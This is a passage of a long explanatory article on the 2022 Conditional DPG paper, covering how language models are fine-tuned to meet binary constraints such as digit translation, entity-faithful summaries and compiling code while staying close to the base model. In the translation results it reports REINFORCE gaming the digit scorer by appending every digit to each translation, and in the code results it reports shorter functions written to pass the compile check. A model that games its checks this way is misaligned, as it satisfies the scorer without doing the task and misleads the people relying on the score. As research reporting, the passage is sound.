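# Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting (Korbak, Elsahar, Kruszewski and Dymetman, 2022)

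## The problem and the target the method aims at

In *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022), Tomasz Korbak, Hady Elsahar, Germán Kruszewski and Marc Dymetman present Conditional DPG (conditional distributional policy gradients). This method fine-tunes a conditional language model (trains an already trained model further) so that its outputs meet a stated requirement while the model otherwise changes as little as possible. A conditional language model turns an input into an output, such as an English sentence into a French one, a news article into a summary, or the first line of a Python function into the rest of it. It gives a probability a(x|c) to each possible output x for a given input c. The original, pretrained or base model is the model before fine-tuning.

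Elsahar, Kruszewski and Dymetman worked at Naver Labs Europe, a research laboratory in France owned by the internet company Naver. Korbak, from the University of Sussex, did the work as an intern at the laboratory. A first version, *Controlling Conditional Language Models with Distributional Policy Gradients*, appeared at a NeurIPS conference workshop in December 2021 and covered summarization and code. The full paper, presented at the ICML conference in 2022, also covers translation.

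According to the podcast The Thesis Review, Elsahar completed a doctorate at the Université de Lyon in 2019 and then studied controlled text generation at Naver. Elsahar is now listed under Meta Superintelligence Labs in *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), a paper on watermarking. Elsahar was also one of three authors who shared credit equally for the work that Conditional DPG extends.

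### Two difficulties

The usual way to change a model's behavior is to collect correct outputs and train the model to imitate them, but for many requirements nobody has such outputs. In one task in the 2022 paper, a translation model must write number words as digits, so that "two" becomes "2" in French rather than "deux", and the human translations in the dataset almost never do that. People often do have a test that can check outputs, though it can't produce them. For example, a program can run a piece of Python and look for an error, or check whether each name in a summary appears in the article. Korbak and colleagues call such a test a binary scorer, b(x,c), which returns 1 if output x meets the requirement for input c and 0 otherwise.

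The other difficulty is that training a model to satisfy a scorer for one property can damage its other qualities. The scorer doesn't reward fluency, accuracy or variety, so the model can lose them. *Energy-Based Models for Code Generation under Compilability Constraints* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2021) reports that a small model rewarded only for producing code that compiles ended up writing mostly one-line functions. Losing earlier abilities through further training is called catastrophic forgetting. The 2022 paper measures something narrower than the name suggests. It tests whether a fine-tuned translation model still translates well, but not whether it can still summarize.

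In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and others had tried to keep the model close to its starting point by subtracting a penalty from the reward as the model moved away. Korbak and colleagues objected in 2021 that this method does not explicitly define the best model, and that the reward and penalty are hard to balance. A year later they showed that the penalty does imply a target of its own. They proposed defining the ideal model first, then training towards it.

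### The closest distribution that passes

That order of work comes from *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020; presented at ICLR 2021). The paper studies free text generation, in which GPT-2 writes without any input, so the base model is a single distribution a(x) over texts. Of all the distributions that meet the constraint, Khalifa and colleagues choose the one closest to a. They reason that the base model's probabilities already reflect fluency and general knowledge, so a new model that stays near them should keep both.

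"Closest" needs a measure, and theirs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a candidate distribution q it is

KL(q, a) = Σ q(x) log( q(x) / a(x) ),

where the sum runs over all texts x. In words: draw texts from q, work out for each how many times more probable it is under q than under a, and average the logarithms. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Swapping q and a generally gives a different number, so KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense, and the order will matter later.

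For a yes/no constraint the closest distribution turns out to be very simple. Throw away every text that fails, keep the others in the same proportions, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1:

p(x) = a(x) b(x) / Z, with Z = Σ a(x) b(x).

The normalizing constant Z is the base model's total probability over all the texts that pass the test, which is the chance that a text sampled from the base model passes. For the Python model in the 2021 code paper, Z was 0.56.

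Khalifa and colleagues derive this answer from a general theorem in information geometry. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a direct proof that takes only a few lines. Let q be any distribution that produces passing texts only. On those texts b(x) = 1, so a(x) = Z p(x). Put that into the formula for KL(q, a) and the logarithm splits in two:

KL(q, a) = KL(q, p) + log(1/Z).

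The second term is the same for every q. The first is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. So p is the unique passing distribution closest to the base model, and its divergence from that model is log(1/Z). This requires Z to be greater than zero, because there is nothing to rescale if the base model can never produce a passing output.

Whatever the training method, a model that always satisfies the constraint must therefore have a KL divergence of at least log(1/Z) from the original model. For the Python model, this minimum is about 0.6 nats. It rises as passing samples become rarer. Khalifa and colleagues, for example, tried requiring that a text contain the word "Wikileaks", which GPT-2 produced in roughly 8 texts out of 100,000, so the minimum was about 9.4 nats.

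The 2020 framework also covers requirements that no single text can pass or fail. Elsahar, Dymetman and Khalifa (2021) explain these with a version of GPT-2 that writes biographies, only about 7% of which are about women. Requiring every biography to be about a woman would replace one bias with another, so the constraint is that half of all outputs should be about women. The closest distribution that meets this constraint again reweights the base model, this time by a factor e^(λφ(x)), where φ(x) is 1 for a biography of a woman and 0 for any other, and λ is chosen to produce the desired share. To get from 7.4% to 50%, e^λ has to be 0.926/0.074, or about 12.5. Each biography of a woman becomes 12.5 times as probable relative to each of the others, and relative probabilities within each group stay the same. As the desired share approaches 100%, λ grows without limit, the probability of the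 other biographies approaches zero, and the result approaches that of the yes/no filter.

Such a distribution is easier to specify than to reach. In the biography experiment, training raised the share of women from 7.4% to 36.7%, still short of half. The 2022 paper uses only yes/no constraints and leaves proportions to future work.

### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, the input is "two cats", the constraint is the digit rule, and the base model has four possible translations.

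| Output | Base model a | Scorer b | a × b | Target p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deux chats | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 chats | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.6 |
| les 2 chats ("the 2 cats") | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| 2 2 2 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The fourth column sums to 0.10, which is Z. Dividing by Z makes each remaining output ten times as probable as under the base model, and "2 chats" stays twice as probable as "les 2 chats". Since p(x)/a(x) is 10 for every output with nonzero probability under the target, its average logarithm is log 10, so the target's divergence from the base model is about 2.3 nats.

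A model that always answers "2 chats" also passes every time, but its divergence from the base model is log(1/0.06), or about 2.8 nats. A model that always answers "2 2 2" has a perfect score too, at a divergence of 4.6 nats. A method that only maximizes the average score does not favor the target over either of these models, or over any other mixture of the three passing outputs, because all of them score exactly 1. Infinitely many distributions therefore achieve the best possible score, which Dymetman calls a degeneracy of binary rewards. Khalifa and colleagues had already remarked in 2020 that perfect compliance is trivial for anyone who does not care about quality or diversity.

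The example also shows a weakness of the target. The scorer accepts "2 2 2", which is not a translation of anything, and its probability rises from 0.01 to 0.1 because filtering multiplies the probability of every output that passes by the same factor. If nonsense makes up a large share of the few outputs that pass, it will also make up a large share of the target, and fixing this requires a better scorer.

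The target is also difficult to sample from. The product a(x)b(x), before division by Z, is an energy-based model, a function that gives each output a non-negative score without requiring the scores to sum to 1. The score is easy to compute for a finished text, but it is hard to use for writing one, because language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and the scorer works only on whole texts. Letting the base model write and discarding the failures gives exact samples from the target, but each sample takes 1/Z attempts on average, which is ten for "two cats" and about 12,500 for the "Wikileaks" constraint. Korbak and colleagues noted in 2021 that this approach is also a poor fit for interactive code completion, where a programmer wants suggestions before the function is complete. The method therefore trains a new model to approximate the target while still writing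 one token at a time.

### A separate target for every input

Neither the 2020 paper nor the 2021 code paper had inputs. Even the Python model wrote its functions from nothing. Translation and summarization are different, because "two cats" is only one of countless inputs, and a good translation of it is a bad translation of everything else. Korbak and colleagues therefore define a target for each input c:

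p_c(x) = a(x|c) b(x,c) / Z_c, with Z_c = Σ a(x|c) b(x,c).

For any single input, this is the same as the unconditional problem, and the uniqueness proof still applies unchanged. The difficulty is that a single model has to approximate the whole collection of targets, which may be infinite and includes targets for inputs not seen in training.

The constant Z_c also differs between source sentences. It was 0.10 in the example, but it might be 0.01 for a sentence with two number words, because both must be translated as digits. If a sentence has no number words, every translation satisfies the digit rule, so Z_c is 1 and the target is the base model.

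The older method could work without knowing Z. With a single target, Z is a single number, and leaving it out scales every training step by the same factor, which the learning rate (the step size setting) can absorb. A single learning rate can't do this for thousands of inputs with different constants. Leaving out Z_c would make each input's influence on training proportional to its pass rate, so the inputs where the model most needs to change would influence it least. For example, a sentence on which the base model passes half the time would count fifty times as much as one on which it passes once in a hundred attempts.

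## How training approaches the target

A language model generates each token from the text so far, but the scorer evaluates only the finished output. To write from the target one token at a time, a model would need the correct probability for every next token. This is the base model's probability for the token, multiplied by the chance that the base model would then produce a passing output, and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the "two cats" example, "deux" as a first word has a base probability of 0.90 but no passing completion, so its target probability is zero. "Les" has a base probability of only 0.03, but its one completion passes, which raises it to 0.3. Calculating these probabilities requires adding up the completions, which is easy with the example's four possible translations but infeasible with a real model.

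Korbak and colleagues therefore train a single model, π, to come close to all the targets on average. π starts as a copy of the base model.

### The objective and its gradient

Their measure of closeness is the cross-entropy between each target and the trained model, averaged over inputs:

L(θ) = E_c [ CE(p_c, π) ], with CE(p_c, π) = −Σ p_c(x) log π(x|c).

Here θ stands for the parameters of π, and E_c is the average over training inputs, such as 5,000 English sentences in the translation task. Cross-entropy equals KL(p_c, π) plus a term that depends only on the target, so minimizing cross-entropy also minimizes the KL divergence.

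The target now comes first in the divergence, which makes this the forward KL. It averages log(p_c/π) over outputs drawn from the target, so it is large when π rarely produces something the target contains. A model that always answers "2 chats" passes every time, yet its forward KL is infinite because it never produces "les 2 chats". Failing outputs increase the forward KL much less. A model that fails half the time but otherwise keeps the target's proportions has a forward KL of only log 2, about 0.7 nats.

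To reduce the loss, training follows its gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest as the parameters change:

∇L = −E_c E_{x~p_c} [ ∇ log π(x|c) ].

In words: draw outputs from the target and make each of them a little more probable. This is ordinary imitation, with the target's outputs as the examples, and nobody has those examples. Importance sampling gets around the problem by drawing from a distribution that is available, here π itself, and weighting each draw by how much more often the target would produce it. Multiplying and dividing by π gives

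∇L = −E_c E_{x~π} [ w(x,c) ∇ log π(x|c) ], with w(x,c) = P_c(x) / (Z_c π(x|c)),

where P_c(x) is the unscaled score a(x|c)b(x,c). A program can compute every part of the weight directly except Z_c.

Suppose that training on "two cats" is partly done, and π has the probabilities in this table (again with invented numbers).

| Output | Target p_c | Trained model π | Weight p_c/π |
|---|---|---|---|
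| deux chats | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 chats | 0.6 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| les 2 chats | 0.3 | 0.05 | 6 |
| 2 2 2 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2 |

"Les 2 chats" gets the largest weight because the model's probability for it is proportionally furthest below the target probability. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method in reinforcement learning, would give each of the three passing outputs a reward of 1. The training update has the same form as REINFORCE's, with the weight in place of the reward, but Korbak and colleagues call the resemblance fairly superficial. The average weight over the model's outputs is 1 throughout training, so training cannot increase it the way REINFORCE increases average reward.

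### The training loop

Each round of Conditional DPG has five steps:

1. Draw N inputs. The experiments used 32.
2. Sample M outputs for each input from the current model: 32 for translation and summarization, 64 for code.
3. For each output, compute the ratio P_c(x)/π(x|c) from the base model's probability, the scorer's result and the current model's probability.
4. Average the M ratios for each input to estimate its Z_c.
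5. Shuffle all the outputs and update the model, weighting each output by its ratio divided by the estimate of Z_c. A small constant added to the estimate prevents division by zero.

The fourth step works because the average of P_c/π over outputs drawn from π is the sum of P_c(x) over all outputs, which is the definition of Z_c. In the first round, π and the base model are identical, so the ratio is 1 for each output that passes and 0 for each that fails, which makes the estimate the share of outputs that pass.

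The experiments ran for 1,000 rounds, or about a million sampled outputs for translation and two million for code. Each run took about five days on two Nvidia V100 processors.

### What dividing by Z_c does

This example returns to the two inputs from the end of the previous section, with pass rates of 0.5 and 0.01, at the start of training. An input's total weight, averaged over its M outputs, determines how much it influences the update. The following figures are calculated from the algorithm and do not appear in the 2022 paper.

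| How training treats Z_c | Weight of input with Z_c = 0.5 | Weight of input with Z_c = 0.01 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same constant for all inputs | proportional to 0.5 | proportional to 0.01 | 50 to 1 |
| Exact value for each input | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Estimate from 32 outputs | 1.00 | 0.28 | 3.6 to 1 |

The last row follows from how outputs are weighted in the first round. If K of the M outputs pass, the estimate of Z_c is K/M and each passing output gets a weight of M/K, so the weights average 1 over the M outputs. If none pass, the average is 0. An input's expected weight is therefore the probability that at least one output passes, 1 − (1 − Z_c)^M. Estimating Z_c removes most of the imbalance, but inputs whose outputs rarely pass still get too little weight. Bringing the second input to 95% of its full weight would take about 300 outputs per round.

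Later work on reinforcement learning arrived at the same expression. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes averaging gradients over only the correct answers and making no update when every answer is wrong. Conditional DPG's first update has the same form. The paper proves that the number of samples changes the objective as well as the noise. As the number grows, the objective moves from something close to the plain average pass rate toward the version that gives hard inputs their full weight. *ANCORA* (2026), a paper on self-play for reasoning models, states the factor 1 − (1 − p)^N for this estimator. The methods differ after the first round because Conditional DPG continues to compare each output with the original base model.

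The practical effect of the error in Z_c probably depends on the pass rates. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, applied a generalization of the method to a 7-billion-parameter model that writes computer-checkable proofs in Lean. Estimating Z_c from four outputs during training was not clearly worse than estimating it beforehand from 128. However, the base model already succeeded in 55% of its attempts on the test problems, so the result is weak evidence about constraints that outputs rarely meet. *FlowRL* (2025) instead trains a small network to predict the normalizing constant from the language model's internal representation of the prompt.

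### Rare constraints

In the translation task, only 0.6% of outputs passed before training. If every sentence had that pass rate, the probability that all 32 samples for a sentence fail would be 0.994^32, or 82%. If pass rates differ between sentences, the average probability can only be higher. At least 82% of inputs, or about 26 of the 32 in a round, should give no signal at first. This is also a calculation from the paper's settings, and it assumes that the 0.6% describes random samples like those used in training. Korbak and colleagues evaluated translations with beam search, a procedure that looks for a highly probable output, and they do not specify whether the 0.6% comes from beam search or from random samples.

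Most of the remaining inputs would have a single passing output, with a weight of 32. If that output is something like "2 2 2", the whole update for the input pushes the model towards nonsense. Over many rounds the better translations should outweigh it in proportion to their share of the target, but the early updates depend heavily on chance.

As training proceeds, the model passes more often and so supplies more examples to learn from. A simpler method, rejection sampling fine-tuning, samples from the base model, discards the failures and trains on the rest. Kruszewski and colleagues show that it minimizes the same forward KL. But its pass rate stays low because it always samples from the base model, and it can overfit to the fixed set of examples it collects.

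### Noise near the target

A different problem appears as π approaches the target and every weight approaches 1. The true gradient is close to zero, but the update from each sampled output still raises that output's probability with a weight near 1, and these updates cancel only on average.

Suppose the model already matches the target for "two cats". Among 32 samples, about 19 should be "2 chats", 10 "les 2 chats" and 3 "2 2 2". If the counts happen to be 23, 8 and 1 instead, the update moves the model away from the target.

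Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022), in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching*, borrowed a remedy from reinforcement learning, where researchers subtract a baseline, usually the average reward, from each reward. This second paper by the same four authors appeared at NeurIPS. For DPG, the average of P(x)/π(x) is Z, so the baseline is Z, which amounts to subtracting 1 from each weight. The subtraction does not change the expected gradient, because the average of ∇ log π over the model's own outputs is zero:

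Σ π(x) ∇ log π(x) = Σ ∇π(x) = ∇ Σ π(x) = ∇1 = 0.

Subtracting 1 from each weight does change the individual updates. In the table above, the weights 0, 1.5, 6 and 2 become −1, 0.5, 5 and 1. Updates on failing outputs now directly lower the probability of those outputs, where before they had no direct effect. Once the model matches the target, every weight is zero and the updates stop.

The NeurIPS paper tested the baseline on GPT-2 writing without inputs. One task required the word "amazing", which appeared in about one in 10,000 of the model's texts before training. With batches of 256 texts, half of the outputs contained the word after a million samples if a baseline was used, but training without one never reached half. Batches of 2,048 also worked with the baseline but needed four million samples, so the main practical gain was that small batches became usable. The variance of the gradient,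 measured directly on two tasks with three random seeds each, was lower with the baseline on both.

Conditional DPG as published has no baseline, and these tests do not show how much one would help in translation or summarization. Kruszewski and colleagues used one in their 2025 work on Lean proofs, subtracting from each output's weight the average weight of the other outputs for the same problem. They also capped the weights at 10. Without the cap, training was unstable at settings near the forward KL, because an output that the target contains but the model almost never produces can have a very large weight.

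### Why training cannot guarantee the constraint

Even a perfectly stable training run would leave some failures. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, point out that fine-tuning never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so the tuned model can still produce every failing output that the base model could.

Blocking forbidden tokens while the model writes can enforce some simple constraints, but it distorts the distribution. Suppose a text starts with A or B with equal probability, and a forbidden word follows A nine times out of ten and never follows B. In the target, only about 9% of texts start with A, because most texts that start with A contain the forbidden word and are excluded. With blocking, half of the texts still start with A.

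Kim and colleagues also prove a more general limit, assuming that P ≠ NP. This widely believed conjecture says that, for some problems, solutions can be checked quickly but not found quickly. Under this assumption, some base model and scorer, both running in polynomial time, define a target distribution that no polynomial-time model writing token by token can match exactly. Polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length. In the proof, the base model writes a hard problem followed by a proposed solution, and the scorer checks the solution. A model that matched the target exactly would give a problem a nonzero probability only if it had a solution. Computing that probability would therefore quickly show whether the problem is solvable, which contradicts the assumption.

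The theorem shows that such cases exist. It does not rule out an exact match for an easy constraint like the digit rule, and it sets no limit on how closely a model can approximate the target.

Their practical answer, GUARD, is to train an approximate model with DPG and then sample from it until an output passes. This guarantees that every final output satisfies the scorer. The identity from the previous section explains the cost, with the trained model now in the place of the base model. If A is the trained model's pass rate and π′ is its distribution after filtering, then

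KL(p, π) = KL(p, π′) + log(1/A).

DPG minimizes the left side, the forward KL. The first term on the right is the distortion that remains after filtering, and the second measures wasted attempts. Neither term can be negative, so reducing the forward KL lowers the upper limit on both.

DPG starts slowly when the constraint is rarely met, so Kim and colleagues begin training from a model whose prompt asks for the required property. In one experiment, Gemma-2B, a small Google model, had to include "amazing" in a 30-token text. The pass rate rose from 0.0023 for the base model to 0.416 after training, which cuts the average number of attempts needed for a passing text from 435 to between two and three. In the other experiment, a version of GPT-2 had to give a story with a negative opening a clearly positive ending, and the pass rate rose from 0.005 to 0.306.

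Prompting alone also raised the pass rate, but the texts became less varied and the word "amazing" tended to appear near the beginning. After DPG training and filtering, the texts were almost as varied as exact samples from the target. However, the guarantee is only as reliable as the scorer, which must run every time someone uses the model.

Filtering out failures does not correct the proportions among the outputs that pass. Kruszewski, Rozen and Dymetman (2023) give an example in *disco*, a paper on an open-source library for these methods. GPT-2 reached a pass rate of 57% on the "amazing" task, with a forward KL of 1.47 nats. By the identity above, discarding the failures would remove only 0.56 nats and leave 0.91. They instead used quasi-rejection sampling, which also discards some passing outputs that the model produces too often. This reduced the divergence to 0.08 nats but kept only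 one output in ten.

### Constraints on proportions

The *disco* library also supplies something that the 2022 paper left to future work, a conditional version of constraints on proportions. It reweights the base model as in the biography example, so that the target for each input is proportional to

a(x|c) exp(λ · φ(x,c)),

where φ can cover several features at once, each with its own weight in λ. The library chooses a single λ for all inputs, so that the features have the desired average across the whole set. A requirement that half of all summaries mention a woman could therefore hold overall without holding for the summaries of any particular article. Training then uses the same Conditional DPG procedure as before.

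The evidence that this works is thin. Kruszewski and colleagues tried to change the personality of the chatbot BlenderBot, aiming for an average classifier score of 0.8 on each of four traits. The averages rose but stayed well below the target: extraversion went from 0.59 to 0.64, "observant" from 0.42 to 0.56, "feeling" from 0.55 to 0.69 and "prospecting" from 0.48 to 0.56. They did not report whether the replies still made sense. In one sample, the chatbot answers a question about the best advice it has ever received with "Human beings do not belong to a single continent".

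## What the experiments found

Korbak and colleagues tested Conditional DPG on four constraints in three tasks. Translations had to use digits, summaries had to name people and places that appear in the article, and Python functions had to compile or, in a separate experiment, follow the PEP8 style guide. For translation and summarization they trained t5-small, a Google model with 60 million parameters. For code they used a 125-million-parameter version of GPT-Neo, an open model similar in design to GPT-3. Both were small for the time, as GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020.

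Each task had 5,000 inputs for training and another 5,000 for testing. None of the methods used reference answers during training. Human translations and summaries served only to grade the results, and the code experiments did not use the original function bodies at all.

The paper compares Conditional DPG with three other methods:

- **DPG with a constant Z** divides every weight by one running average instead of estimating Z_c for each input.
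- **REINFORCE** gives a reward of 1 for a passing output and 0 for a failing one.
- **KL-penalized reinforcement learning** subtracts β times the divergence from the base model, KL(π, a), from that reward. The Korbak and colleagues slides for ICML identify the algorithm as PPO (proximal policy optimization), which limits the size of each update. A schedule adjusts β during training to keep the divergence near a chosen value.

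Besides pass rates and quality scores, the paper reports each model's divergence from the base model and its forward KL from the target. The forward KL is an estimate and can be much too low. The program samples outputs from the model being trained and estimates Z_c from them, as in training. If no sample for an input passes, that input adds zero to the average, as though the model had matched its target perfectly. With a rare constraint, this makes the model look closer to the target before training than it is, which understates its progress. The estimate can also be too low for a model that has moved far from the target, because the samples will not include target outputs that the model has almost stopped producing.

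### Translation

The English sentences came from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings, and the training sentences all contained number words. For each number word in the English sentence, the scorer checks whether the matching digit appears anywhere in the French.

Conditional DPG raised the pass rate from 0.006 to 0.7 and cut the estimated forward KL almost in half. DPG with a constant Z did much worse. Translation quality hardly fell, as measured by BLEU, which counts how many of a translation's words and sequences of two, three and four words also appear in a human reference translation. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), points out that some loss in BLEU is unavoidable because the references almost never use digits.

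For example, if a hypothetical 20-word translation matches its reference exactly, replacing one word in the middle with a digit breaks one single-word match, two two-word matches, three three-word matches and four four-word matches. The score falls from 100 to about 86. A small model's translations already differ from the references in many places, so the same change lowers their score by less. Even so, a very small drop is good evidence that the rest of each sentence stayed about as close to the reference as before.

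REINFORCE also learned to pass, but by adding all the digits to the end of every translation, and its BLEU score collapsed. The scorer checks only that the right digit is present, so a string of all the digits works for any sentence. The target distribution almost excludes such translations because the base model gives them a tiny probability. The KL-penalized method, by contrast, stayed so close to the base model that its pass rate did not improve.

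Because the digit rule is a simple lookup, training on it can also push the model away from some good translations. English often uses "one" without counting anything, as in "one must admit", and a natural French version of that phrase has no number word. If the scorer's list of number words includes "one", that translation fails. BLEU is too coarse to separate this damage from the change the researchers wanted.

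### Summarization

The articles came from CNN and the Daily Mail. A summary passes if it contains at least four named entities and all of them also occur in the article. Without the minimum of four, a summary with no named entities would pass. An automatic recognizer finds the entities, which can be people, places, organizations, nationalities, buildings or events. Dates and numbers don't count because they can be written in too many different ways.

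Conditional DPG was the only method that steadily reduced the forward KL. DPG with a constant Z came closest, but its divergence began to rise again after about 500 rounds. The summaries from Conditional DPG changed in several ways:

- They contained more named entities.
- A larger share of those entities appeared in the article.
- They included more of the entities that the human summaries mention.
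- They repeated fewer word pairs.
- Their ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with the human summary, rose.

The rise in ROUGE is surprising because training never used the human summaries. *Controlling Conditional Language Models with Distributional Policy Gradients* suggests that the base model was biased toward mentioning fewer correct names than human writers do, and that the constraint reduced this bias. That is plausible, but the length of the summaries may also have contributed. For all five articles with printed samples, the Conditional DPG summary is longer than the base model's, and a longer summary has more chances to match words in the reference. Five examples are too few to show how much each factor contributed.

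REINFORCE produced many more named entities. It covered more of the entities in the human summaries, but the share of its own entities that appeared in the article did not rise, and its ROUGE score fell. Many of the extra entities were irrelevant or invented. The KL-penalized model again stayed extremely close to the base model.

The constraint also does little to check whether a summary is true. One article is about Sammy Griner, a boy famous from an internet meme, whose father Justin needs a kidney transplant. Laney Griner, Justin's wife and Sammy's mother, started a fundraising campaign. The summary from Conditional DPG attributes the campaign to "Laney Griner, his wife and mother". The base model had already written "his wife and mother", and fine-tuning added a correct name to this false description. The summary fails the scorer, but not because of the false relationship, since the scorer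 only counts and matches names.

The model trained with REINFORCE produced the only passing summary of that article. The summary is mostly sentences copied from the article, and it stops in the middle of the last one. Copying is a safe way to use only names from the source. In another example, the base model wrote "porto lost 3-1 to porto" about a match in which Porto beat Bayern Munich. Every name in that false claim appears in the article. The summary from the model trained with Conditional DPG leaves out the claim but stops in the middle of a quotation.

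Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, report that individual measures of a summary's factual accuracy are still unreliable, but that a combination of them catches more kinds of error. They use several measures to choose the better of two similar summaries, drop the pairs on which the measures disagree strongly, and train on the remaining preferences. This improved factual consistency in both older and newer models. Conditional DPG could use a better scorer without changing the algorithm, but the 2022 summarisation experiments tested only the name check.

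### Code

Here GPT-Neo had to complete a Python function from its first line, which was taken from public code on GitHub. The body of the paper defines the compilation scorer backwards, with a score of 1 if Python raises an exception, and the thesis repeats the mistake. The appendix describes the actual test, which passes the function to Python's `compile_command` and gives a score of 1 if this returns a compiled code object.

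Conditional DPG raised the share of functions that compile from about 40% to about 65%. The functions' average length and complexity stayed close to the base model's. Complexity here is the number of nodes in a function's syntax tree, a diagram of how its parts fit together. This count distinguishes a long function with structure from one that repeats itself.

These measures show why the pass rate alone is misleading. REINFORCE learned to write shorter functions, which leave less room for mistakes. The KL-penalized method wrote longer functions that were structurally simpler and severely repetitive. The appendix includes samples for `def __init__(self):`, the standard first line of the function that sets up a new Python object. The table gives one sample from each model.

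| Model | Sample, in full or in part | Compiles? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | `self.x_template = elem_self.template "x_template"` | No |
| Conditional DPG | `self.context = 100` | Yes |
| DPG with a constant Z | `pass` | Yes |
| REINFORCE | `self.screen = screen` | Yes |
| KL-penalized | `self.headers_headers_headers_headers_…` | Yes |

In the compilation experiment, all nine printed samples from the KL-penalized method compile, compared with four of the nine from Conditional DPG. The KL-penalized method's last sample repeats "headers" for many lines, but it is valid code because Python allows long variable names. Nine samples per method are too few to estimate a rate, but anyone reading them would probably prefer the Conditional DPG model despite its lower score.

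The compilation test checks only syntax. Python doesn't run a function's body when compiling it, so a function can pass even if it does the wrong job or calls something that doesn't exist. One passing sample from Conditional DPG sets three variables to `response()`, but nothing in the sample indicates what `response` is. The rise from 40% to 65% therefore shows that the model makes fewer syntax errors, but not that the functions work. *Controlling Conditional Language Models with Distributional Policy Gradients* leaves constraints on program behavior for future work.

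The PEP8 experiment used a stricter scorer, which gives a 1 only if an automatic style checker finds no violations. The base model averaged about four violations per function. Conditional DPG reduced this average and made more functions compile, because many of the violations the checker reports are also compilation errors.

Korbak and colleagues also looked for side effects in batches of 10,280 samples from each model. Conditional DPG reduced every common type of compilation error and style violation, and in summaries it increased every kind of named entity, including rare ones. It kept the overall frequencies of words and word pieces close to those of the base model, while both reinforcement learning methods tended to lose rare words and word pieces. The frequency comparison is useful because the paper's repetition score for summaries is computed within each text and would not detect a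 model that gave many articles nearly the same summary.

### Why a constant Z was almost enough for code

DPG with a constant Z came close to Conditional DPG on code, especially on compilation, but not on summaries. Korbak and colleagues attribute the difference to Z_c varying less from input to input for code than for summarization, which makes a single constant a better substitute for the individual values. They measure this variation as the standard deviation of Z_c divided by its average.

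A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that common constraints limit this variation. Z_c is a probability, so it lies between 0 and 1. If its average is m, the standard deviation divided by the average can be at most

√((1 − m) / m).

For compilation, m is about 0.4 and the limit is about 1.2. For translation, where the base model's average pass rate is 0.006, the limit is about 13. Pass rates for a rare constraint need not vary this much, since every input could have the same low rate, but a single constant can be much further off than it can for a common constraint. Estimating Z_c therefore matters most when some inputs are much harder than others.

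### A later rerun

*Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023) repeats the summarization and compilation experiments with the same two base models. Again, ROUGE scores rose without training on reference summaries, and more of the generated functions compiled, so the main effects did not depend on a single set of training runs.

The 2023 paper also replaces the forward KL with other measures of closeness. On both tasks, training came closer to the target with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average. This changes the weight on each output. If w is the original weight p_c/π, the new one is

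log((1 + w) / 2).

In the "two cats" example from the previous section, the weight of "les 2 chats" drops from 6 to 1.25, and the weight of a failing output drops from 0 to −0.69. An output with an extremely large weight can no longer dominate an update, which probably explains the improvement. The target from 2022 remained sound in this comparison, but the forward KL was not the best way to approach it.

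### Settings of the KL-penalized baseline

The failures of KL-penalized reinforcement learning are harder to interpret because the appendix lists only one setting for it, with an initial β of 0.2 and a target divergence of 6.0, for both T5 and GPT-Neo. Computing time may have limited the search for better values. Each run takes five days on two processors, so training four methods once on each of four constraints already takes 160 processor-days.

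A single target divergence does not suit such different constraints. If 40% of functions compiled for every input, a model could produce only functions that compile at a divergence of log(1/0.4), or about 0.9 nats. The target was 6.0, more than six times as high. The schedule weakens the penalty while the divergence is below its target, so the penalty may have done little to prevent the repetitive code, and a lower target might have worked better.

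In translation, a divergence of 6.0 nats should have been enough for a much higher pass rate. If every sentence started with a pass rate of 0.6%, a model could reach 70% at a divergence of about 3 nats. Even with β fixed at 0.2, the best balance between reward and penalty would give a pass rate of about 47%. These figures are calculated from the published settings and assume that the 0.6% rate also applies to random samples. If it does, a model that barely changes has failed to maximize its reward minus the penalty, so the penalty alone does not explain the result. The rarity of passing outputs does not explain it either, because REINFORCE learned from equally rare rewards.

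The experiments give good evidence that Conditional DPG avoided the damage REINFORCE caused on these tasks, but much weaker evidence that it is better than a well-tuned KL penalty. To test that, researchers would need to train the KL-penalized method with several values of β and compare its translations with those of a Conditional DPG model that has the same pass rate.

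## Reinforcement learning and forgetting: what later work shows

Conditional DPG is closely related to KL-penalized reinforcement learning, a competing method in the 2022 experiments. In a NeurIPS paper from the same year, Korbak and colleagues proved that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also moves a model towards a definite target distribution.

### The target behind the KL penalty

For a single input, the penalized reward of an output x is

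r(x) − β log( π(x) / a(x) ),

where r(x) is the original reward and β is the strength of the penalty. To get the target, multiply each of the base model's probabilities by e^(r(x)/β) and rescale:

p_β(x) = a(x) e^(r(x)/β) / Z_β.

Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(π, p_β) = log Z_β − R/β,

where R is the model's average penalized reward. Since log Z_β does not depend on π, the divergence falls whenever R rises. Maximizing the penalized reward is therefore the same as minimizing the reverse KL to p_β. Ziegler and others had mentioned this optimum in 2019, but without a derivation.

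With a yes/no scorer, each passing output becomes e^(1/β) times as probable relative to the failing ones, and the proportions within each group stay the same. This is the reweighting from the biography example, with 1/β in place of λ. The following table gives the target's pass rate, calculated from the formula, for inputs on which the base model passes 50%, 10% and 1% of the time.

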